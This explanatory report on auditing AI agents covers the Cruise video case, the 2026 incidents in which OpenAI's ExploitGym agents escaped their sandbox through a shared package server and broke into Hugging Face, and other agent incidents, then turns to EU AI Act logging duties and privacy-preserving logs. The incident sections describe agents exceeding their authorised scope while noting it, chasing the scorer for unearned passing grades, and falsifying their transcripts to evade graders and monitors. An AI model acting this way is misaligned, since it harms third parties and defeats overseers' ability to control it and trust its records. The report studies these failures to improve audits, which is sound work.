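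Cruise had video of the whole event. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had shown it only the part up to the first stop, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise said it had shown the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired, reported in January 2024 that employees had tried to play the full video in meetings with regulators. The firm said that connection problems had interfered in some of the meetings and that the employees hadn't pointed out the dragging.

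Later that year, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over incomplete crash reports. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report.

The taxi could have passed an audit that checked only whether it had recorded the collision. An auditor should also check whether an investigator can obtain the whole recording, without relying on the company to choose a clip or describe what it shows. The motion data would help because they are small enough to hand over in full. If the wheel-speed record showed the taxi moving again after a clip ended, the investigator would know to ask for the rest of the video.

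## What did the agent incidents of 2026 show about these audits?

The evidence of a break-in in July 2026 was split between two companies, whereas in the Cruise case one company held a recording that its regulators needed. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had logs of the break-in but didn't know whose agents were responsible, while OpenAI had the transcripts but didn't know its agents had attacked anyone.

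This is the best documented of four incidents from 2026. In one of the others, an agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Another involved breaches during misconfigured evaluations, which Anthropic disclosed. In the third, agents that the UK AI Security Institute was testing acted against real people and organizations.

### What OpenAI's agents could reach

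OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can exploit a given software flaw. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access. They could install software only through an internal server that supplied copies of public packages. Each task allowed an agent to attack one target program through one specified flaw. OpenAI had switched off its cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability.

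The package server undid much of this isolation. The agents shared it, so they could leave messages there for one another, and it could fetch material from outside. By exploiting flaws in the server, the agents reached the internet, where they found credentials that other people had accidentally made public. Like the sync job in the document agent's shared folder, the server widened the agents' effective scope, which now included other agents, the internet and whatever those credentials opened.

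METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The investigation found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the great majority never used that board.

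### From attack to attribution

| Date in July | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents reach the internet |
| 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face, which then shuts them out |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks whether the intrusion affected its own data |
| 19 | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to the ExploitGym agents |
| 20 | OpenAI and Hugging Face connect their investigations |
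| 21 | OpenAI discloses its role |

Hugging Face noticed the attack through a system that uses a language model to sort security signals. It then had other models analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) correctly attributed the attack to autonomous agents but could not identify the model behind them. The agents mainly used a research model that OpenAI had never released, whereas the disclosure suggested either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an unrestricted open one.

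OpenAI and Hugging Face linked the agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face by comparing records, and neither could have established the link as firmly from its own records alone. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with a third company. When they asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials, they learned that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server.

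The alert on 19 July concerned agents breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure, not Hugging Face's. It came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began to stop the runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 entries in a store of passwords and keys. Without this break-in, OpenAI might have taken longer to discover its part in the attack of 11–13 July.

### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble for weeks. Agents first used the package server to ask one another for help on 12 May. On 26 May, other agents used leaked credentials to write files to Hugging Face, though OpenAI considers this a separate episode. Around then, an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access.

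On 27 June, a security tool detected agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package server to communicate and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later, the agents' traffic crashed the server, and responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server, closed the flaw and removed a credential that all the agents had shared. It resumed the cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

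This was mainly a failure of review. The tool had recorded the activity, and the responders had identified its source two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet know of the message board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes some signs as missed and others as not acted on. The staff's job was also harder than it looks in hindsight, because a test of hacking ability sets off security alarms even when every agent stays within its scope.

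OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor models' reasoning text would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company made this assessment after learning what to look for, and the claim is hard to judge without the system's false alarm rate. The alert in June didn't stop the run, so another alert might not have either. OpenAI's new response rule may therefore matter more. Under this rule, teams that receive a serious alert are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

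### Working from 1,300 transcripts

Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. That selection was likely to leave out agents that had used the message board in other ways. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied a larger set of transcripts from agents that had interacted with the board. The investigators ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning text, and a copy of the board's contents.

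The investigators tested whether transcripts were missing by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the action that had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the board's activity. Even if they had traced all 100, up to about 3 percent of the roughly 63,000 messages, or 1,900, could have come from agents whose transcripts they lacked, by the 3/n rule. Many transcripts were also incomplete, partly because containers had reset, and these gaps lowered the estimated coverage to a little over 90 percent.

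The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed the times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI had retrieved. The reconstructed times were accurate enough to put the main events in order, but they would be less useful for a rule such as P-7, which can depend on a few seconds.

Three people could not read all the transcripts, which often ran to millions of tokens, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. Sol was also one of the two models under investigation and had powered about 5 percent of the agents. It overlooked a large amount of data for one chart, reported nonexistent differences between two datasets, and once did not make clear that an agent's deceptive act was malicious. METR found no sign that Sol had lied but could not rule it out. A model from another developer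 could have checked some of this work, though it might have shared some of Sol's weaknesses.

Safety filters also hindered both investigations. Commercial models refused to process Hugging Face's attack logs, so Hugging Face used an open-weight model on its own computers. METR could use Sol properly only after OpenAI switched off its cyber classifiers. Hugging Face recommends choosing and testing a model for such work before an incident.

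The two August reports don't always agree. For the same discovery, at about 9:40 on 10 July, METR counts two working credentials and OpenAI counts 14. The difference doesn't change the overall account of events, but it is a reason to treat other details with caution, especially those that no person checked.

OpenAI also set the limits of the outside investigation. It chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important without saying so. The investigators could not query the main model or search OpenAI's systems themselves, and had to rely on the company's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether the safeguards had worked, or how well OpenAI had responded. METR had earlier set out what a full investigation should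 cover, including the role of particular training runs, and according to The Decoder it acknowledged that this could take weeks or months.

METR says it didn't want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders, and that this influenced some of its decisions about drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions, but any auditor that needs a developer's invitation faces the same pressure.

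### What the agents were trying to do

The investigators had analysis agents label the motives in the reasoning text of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour with the most new participants. An agent could have several motives. Of the 100, 97 wanted access to or information about the program that scored their task, 89 wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 21 wanted to help other agents. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 percent, and solutions or transcripts for about 30 percent.

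METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI's report describes them as looking for solutions. The labels are only weak evidence for METR's reading, because METR didn't have time to inspect them closely and an agent that searched for another agent's transcript could have had either aim. The reports agree that the agents wanted a passing score without solving the task as intended. Many tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and those 198 included 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

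The reasoning text is better evidence on whether the agents recognized that they were exceeding their scope. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR often found such recognition, though it looked for it in only 10 to 30 transcripts. A search of the whole set found three to six agents that had considered alerting a person, but none did.

### Altered transcripts

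Agents had worked out early how to produce the answers the scorer expected. But because they believed a model would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way, many began to look for ways to falsify the transcripts. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers without doing this.

Some attempts to alter the record succeeded. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, in which the record showed one command although a different one had run. All the cases it found were small, obvious tests, but it can't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors read a different record from the one METR received, but the published accounts don't establish whether they did.

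Here the agents altered their own records during ordinary test runs, whereas Dai and colleagues had to falsify aider's record themselves. Zhao's proofs assume a log contains no such false entries. To check a disputed command, an auditor would need a record of processes kept outside the agent, like the one Dai and colleagues kept.

### Three other incidents

The UK AI Security Institute had agents solve cybersecurity challenges with internet access and some safeguards turned off. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that the institute provided the internet access deliberately but did not explicitly tell the agents what they were forbidden to do online. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of these to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and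 two to GPT-5.6 Sol.

According to the institute's technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes, the activity lasted from 25 to 28 July. The attempts failed, and the institute knows of no resulting harm. Its own monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July. Cyber Daily reports that an investigation began within an hour, but the agents had already been active for about three days. The institute lists five factors that may have contributed but does not establish how much each one mattered. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* adds that the institute saw signs of possible deception and had not anticipated such severe behaviour.

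Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July covered evaluations dating back to April. The company described them as misconfigured, meaning the agents could access or do more than the evaluators intended. In the Medicare case, the access happened on 18 June, and the Australian government was told on 10 September.

| Incident | Start | Notice | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face's own disclosure, 16 July | 5 |
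| Hugging Face | 11 July | OpenAI's disclosure of its role, 21 July | 10 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 25 July | Public report, 4 August | 10 |
| Medicare | 18 June | Australian government told, 10 September | 84 |
| Anthropic | April, for the earliest evaluations | Public disclosure, 30 July | At least 91 |

The delays aren't strictly comparable, because some notices went to the public and one went to a government. Each total also combines the time taken to notice an incident with the time taken to report it. For Medicare, the 84 days could have passed before anyone noticed the access, or while people who knew about it decided whom to tell. Better monitoring would help if detection was slow, and a firm notification deadline would help if reporting was.

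### What an audit could have caught beforehand

| Failure | Example | Check before the run |
|---|---|---|
| Scope setting | A shared server linked agents that should have been isolated | Draw the paths out of the sandbox and try them |
| Recording | Transcripts lacked times and contained false entries | Compare a few test runs with an outside record |
| Review | Staff traced an alert to its source but let the run continue | Stage a violation and see whether anyone stops it |
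| Disclosure | The Australian government waited 84 days | Check who must tell whom, and by when |

An audit would have been most likely to catch these problems during scope setting. Some of the flaws that let OpenAI's agents onto the internet were previously unknown, so a scanner would probably have missed them. But an auditor who drew a graph of the environment would have found an arrow from every agent to the package server and another from the server to the outside. The auditor would then have answered "maybe" for internet access, which was reason enough to add a second barrier. The path between agents was easier to find. The agents didn't need a flaw for the first message board, because they wrote files with the credential that OpenAI had given them.

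Anthropic's evaluators could have checked for a misconfiguration by trying to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox. The UK institute's gap was visible in its instructions, because a contract for the task would have had to say which internet addresses the agents could use and what they could do there.

A pilot run might have revealed the behaviour too, but a small pilot could easily have missed it. Agents overstepped in 8.2 percent of the institute's runs. At that rate, ten independent pilot runs would miss the behaviour about 43 percent of the time, and thirty would miss it about 8 percent of the time. The pilot would also have needed a simulated internet, or it could have caused the harm it was meant to prevent.

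The failure of review is harder to detect from documents. OpenAI had a monitoring tool, on-call staff and a process for handling incidents, so an auditor who only checked that these existed would have been satisfied. A drill could have tested whether the staff had the authority to stop an expensive run and would use it. An auditor can check beforehand that a disclosure plan names the people to notify and sets deadlines (legal duties are a separate question), but can't tell from the plan whether the company will follow it when the news is embarrassing.

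### Incidents that nobody published

These four incidents are a selected sample, because somebody had to notice each one, connect it to an agent and make it public. Three happened during tests by organizations that study AI models and keep detailed records. An ordinary firm whose agent did something similar might have no transcripts and never find out.

The selection also makes it hard to say how common such behaviour is. Only the UK institute's case includes a clear count of runs, and those runs combined several models and had some safeguards turned off. OpenAI's agents also lacked its normal protections. The company reports that using the harness and instructions from its products can reduce the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. This result is preliminary and comes from a test OpenAI designed after the incident, but it is a good reason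 not to apply the July figures to products in ordinary use.

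## What do laws and standards require, and who may see the records?

The European Union's AI Act doesn't require firms to keep transcripts for most agents, and a firm whose agent has misbehaved may have none. The Act's logging duties cover only high-risk systems and don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The technical standards meant to explain how to meet those duties are still drafts. Regulators will be able to demand the logs, but the logging rules don't give a client whose bank details have leaked a right to see them.

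### Which systems the logging duties cover

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text, under which a system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act covers uses such as recruitment, biometrics and the administration of justice. Annex I covers products such as medical devices and lifts. AI in the product category is high-risk only if it is the product itself or a safety component of it, and a third party must assess the product.

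The document agent probably falls into neither group as long as it only summarizes folders and emails the results. If the firm started using it to rank job applicants, the agent's purpose would become high-risk. The firm would then take on the duties of a provider, who develops a system or puts it on the market, as well as those of a deployer, who uses it. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task, but never a system that profiles people. Ranking applicants almost certainly involves profiling.

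The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, applies the duties to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I products from 2 August 2028. Lawmakers postponed the Annex III date from 2 August 2026 because the standards and the national authorities weren't ready.

A system that reaches the market before the relevant date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. The same applies to later units of the same type and model if at least one unit was sold before that date. Agents change often, so whether they have to comply will often depend on whether a new model or tool counts as a significant change. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed significantly.

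Under the amendment, the Act's requirements don't apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery, which could include the archive robot. The European Commission must instead write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. It has to carry over the rules on logging, human oversight and the provider's retention of logs. Article 26, which covers deployers, isn't on the list, so a firm that buys such a robot might have no duty under these rules to keep the robot's logs.

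### What the Act requires

| Article | Who has to act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand, monitor, override and stop it |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months, assign competent overseers and monitor the system |

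Under Article 12, the logs should help people identify risks and substantial modifications, help the provider monitor the system after release, and help the deployer monitor its operation.

Six months is a minimum. The period has to suit the system's purpose, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change it. A firm that kept logs for only six months could delete the record of a March email in September, before a client discovered a leak in October. Providers have to keep their technical documentation for ten years, so a regulator could learn years later how the agent was supposed to log emails but find no log of the email in question.

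The phrase "under their control" also matters because the deploying firm may have only its gateway's log if the developer runs the harness on its own servers. The provider's instructions must describe any mechanism that lets deployers collect, store and interpret the agent's logs, so a buyer can check for one before signing a contract.

Article 14 covers what overseers must be able to do, including staying aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the deployer to give them the necessary training, authority and support. An auditor can check training records and test the stop button. But Zhao points out that a log of Alvarez's approvals is not evidence that Alvarez understood the system's limits or was alert to automation bias.

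### Why a duty to log doesn't settle a claim

Article 12 requires logs of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd with a database, to show at least when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. Another rule requires two competent people to confirm each identification separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. An auditor can check whether the log names two people for each match.

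No such list exists for other high-risk systems. If the applicant-ranking agent emails a rejection letter, Article 12 doesn't specify whether the log must include the recipient, the attachment or a person's approval. The provider decides which events are relevant to the three purposes. It could reasonably conclude that an entry reading "email sent" is enough to monitor the system's operation, but an auditor couldn't use that entry to check the claim that a person approves every rejection.

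Article 12 also doesn't require a second record from a source outside the provider's control. A harness could leave an email out of its log and still have the logging capability that the Act requires, and the auditor would have no other record to compare the log with. Zhao's method fills this gap by naming the records for each claim and who or what writes them, but the Act doesn't require anyone to use it.

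*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of system events alone don't satisfy Article 12 when people and AI share high-risk work. It says many serious failures come from unclear roles, faulty delegation or poor oversight, which a list of inputs, outputs and tool calls doesn't show. This is a sensible argument for recording who handed what to whom. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether the law requires such records, and they can't apply Article 12 to anyone before December 2027.

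### Which documents have legal force

Standards could supply some of the missing detail. A harmonised European standard would matter most, because a provider that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. No such standard exists yet for logging.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing *prEN 18229-1*, which covers terms, requirements and guidance for logging. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, describes it as the European counterpart of an international draft, ISO/IEC 24970. The ISO/IEC draft, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, sets out common capabilities and an information model for recording events. The German standards body DIN (2026) published a third draft, on human oversight, for comment.

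Zhao also draws on documents from outside Europe. An IETF working group is developing AIMS, a draft on agents' identities and permissions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has two drafts, on documentation and evaluation. OWASP, a software security community, publishes a list of the ten main security risks for agents.

| Document | Subject | Kind | Status in autumn 2026 |
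|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 | Logs and oversight for high-risk systems | Law | In force, but these duties apply from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging by AI systems | Draft standard | Final draft |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging by AI systems | Draft standard | Under approval, not harmonised |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Draft standard | Open for comment until 7 October |
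| AIMS | Agents' identities and permissions | Draft | First working-group version, September |
| NIST AI 300-1 | Documentation of models and datasets | Draft guidance | First public draft, July |
| NIST AI 200-2 | Evaluation of AI systems | Draft guidance | First public draft, August |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Security risks | Guidance | Published December 2025 |

A draft can sound more binding than it is. AIMS states that audit records "MUST be tamper-evident", but the requirement applies only to software that claims to implement AIMS, and the text may still change. A customer can make any of these documents binding by writing it into a contract.

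The documents also have different gaps. OWASP's list recommends logging the arguments that determine an action's effect, but AIMS omits them from its minimum fields. NIST AI 300-1 covers models and datasets but leaves whole systems to future work. A developer could therefore fill in its templates without describing the approval step that determines whether the document agent may send an email.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents lists auditability as one of ten principles for managing their risks, separately from least privilege, traceable identity and human oversight. The report is a statement by experts and creates no legal duty. Bengio and colleagues argue that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and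 that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. The July attack on Hugging Face fits that view, because staff had traced an alert but let the tests continue.

### Who can audit, and what they can obtain

| Auditor | What it can obtain | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The harness's code, its own tests and any logs it hosts | Judges its own product and may lack the customer's records |
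| Deploying firm | Its gateway and authorization records, and any logs the product lets it export | Judges its own conduct and may not see inside the product |
| Paid external auditor | Whatever the contract allows | The client usually chooses and pays the auditor |
| Regulator | Logs, documents and explanations that the law lets it demand | Needs legal authority, staff and a reason to look |
| Outside researcher | Public documents, products on sale and whatever a company shares | The Act's logging rules give no right to the logs |

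A contract determines much of what the second and third of these can do. Zhao advises buyers to ask before signing who writes each record and whether they, or an auditor they choose, can obtain it. Buyers of the document agent should also ask for test results for the exact version on sale.

Under the AI Act, a provider must give the competent authority access to logs under the provider's control if the authority makes a reasoned request. The responsible authority depends partly on who built the agent. The Commission's AI Office supervises most agents whose developer also made the underlying model. If a different company made the model, a national authority is usually responsible.

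This can split an investigation between regulators. Suppose a firm buys an agent from the company that made the agent's model. The AI Office would supervise that company, but a national authority would supervise the firm, so the harness's log and the mail gateway's log could fall under different authorities. The amendment requires the authorities to cooperate, and an audit that compares the two logs would depend on that cooperation.

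The AI Office can order access to the systems it supervises, require companies to keep data that might otherwise disappear, inspect premises and copy records. It can also appoint independent auditors and fine companies that supply misleading information. For some failures to cooperate, it can add daily penalties of up to 5 percent of a company's average daily income. It can enter premises only in the European Union, so for servers elsewhere it would have to rely on its orders and penalties.

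Others can sometimes obtain the records indirectly. A body that protects fundamental rights, for instance one investigating discrimination against job applicants, can ask the supervising authority for the documents it needs. The authority can then request them from the company. A rejected applicant can also complain to a regulator. These provisions don't give the applicant or a university researcher direct access to the log.

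Researchers therefore depend on what they can buy or what companies let them see. Mayoral-Vilches could take apart a humanoid robot without its maker's permission, but METR could read the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI let it.

An outside audit isn't always required before release either. Among Annex III systems, only biometric ones can currently require an assessment by a notified body, an organization authorized to check compliance, so the provider of the applicant-ranking agent would assess it internally. Illinois will require annual independent audits starting in 2028. When a system under the AI Office needs an outside assessment, the Commission assigns the work to a notified body and the provider pays for it. This is better than letting the provider choose the auditor it expects to be most lenient.

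The public sees much less. The AI Office must publish its decisions on violations and binding commitments, including the companies' names and any penalties, while taking confidentiality into account. It doesn't have to publish logs. Developers can choose to publish an Auditability Card beside each claim, as Zhao suggests. The card shows what records exist but not what they contain.

### Whom detailed logs can harm

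The log that is most useful to an auditor may also intrude most on other people's privacy. The document agent's full log contains clients' bank details, the text of private documents and the firm's instructions to the model. It may also contain passwords and show which actions trigger an alarm, so anyone who steals it could learn how to avoid setting one off.

Employers can also use audit records to monitor their employees. If the authorization server shows that Alvarez approved thirty files in nine seconds, an auditor has good evidence that Alvarez didn't read them. Alvarez's manager could use the same timestamps to compare employees' speed or count their breaks. Article 26 requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. It doesn't require the workers' consent or restrict what employers do with the logs, though data protection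 and employment law may.

Companies also have legitimate trade secrets, but they can use secrecy to hide embarrassing facts too. To address both concerns, the Act gives regulators access and binds them to confidentiality. Information that the AI Office collects through its new powers may be used only for the purposes of the Act.

### Four ways to limit the harm

| Method | What an auditor can still check | What the auditor loses |
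|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Rules that depend only on the remaining fields | Rules that depend on the hidden names or text |
| Limited retention | Everything, until the deletion date | Most questions about older actions |
| Controlled access | Any rule that the full log can settle | The freedom to publish the evidence so that others can repeat the check |
| Cryptographic proofs | The particular statement that the firm proves | Other questions, and actions missing from the log |

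Redaction works well if the firm plans it. Suppose the firm replaces each email address with a code, and the gateway and the authorization server use the same codes. An auditor can still match every delivery with a grant for the same recipient, but can't tell whether code 417 stands for the lawyer or the press unless somebody trustworthy holds the key.

Redacting an entry can also break its seal, because the redacted entry no longer matches the original checksum. To prevent this, the harness can add a random number to each field, compute a checksum for each field, then compute the entry's checksum from those. To hide the recipient later, the firm gives the auditor only that field's checksum. The auditor combines it with the checksums of the visible fields and confirms that the entry is unchanged. The random number stops the auditor from finding the address by testing guesses against the checksum.

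A limited retention period should reflect how long it takes to discover violations. The Australian government learned of the Medicare access after 84 days, by which time a 30-day log of it would have been deleted. Deleting full transcripts within weeks may suit an ordinary agent, but a high-risk one generally needs at least six months of automatic logs. The AI Office can order a company to keep data, but the order can't recover what the company has already deleted.

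Controlled access keeps the full log in one place, where an approved auditor can search it but not take copies. Unlike redaction and cryptographic proofs, it lets the auditor check rules that depend on what a record means, such as a rule against identifying somebody in an email. Everybody else has to trust the auditor's report, so the auditor should be able to choose which searches to run and what period they cover. The log should record what the auditor opens, because auditors can misuse private information too.

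A client can use a cryptographic proof to confirm that the entry about their bank details belongs to the sealed log, without seeing anyone else's data. The firm combines the entries' checksums in pairs, then keeps combining the results in pairs until one checksum remains for an outside party to hold. A log of about a million entries takes 20 rounds, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. To check their entry, the client needs only that entry and 20 other checksums.

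A zero-knowledge proof goes further by showing that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. The firm could prove that each of the 400 emails in its sealed gateway log matches a grant in the sealed server log, and the auditor would learn nothing about the recipients. But somebody has to write the rule precisely enough for a program to check. The proof also covers only what the two logs contain, so the proof about the document agent's emails would still be valid if the agent had published a file through the sync job.

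The firm could give an independent auditor controlled access to the document agent's full log for six months and keep a redacted version for longer. Zhao recommends that the second record, such as the gateway's, contain only the fields that the decision rule needs. An auditor checking P-7 needs the recipient, the attachment's checksum, the grant and the time, so the gateway wouldn't have to store the email's text.
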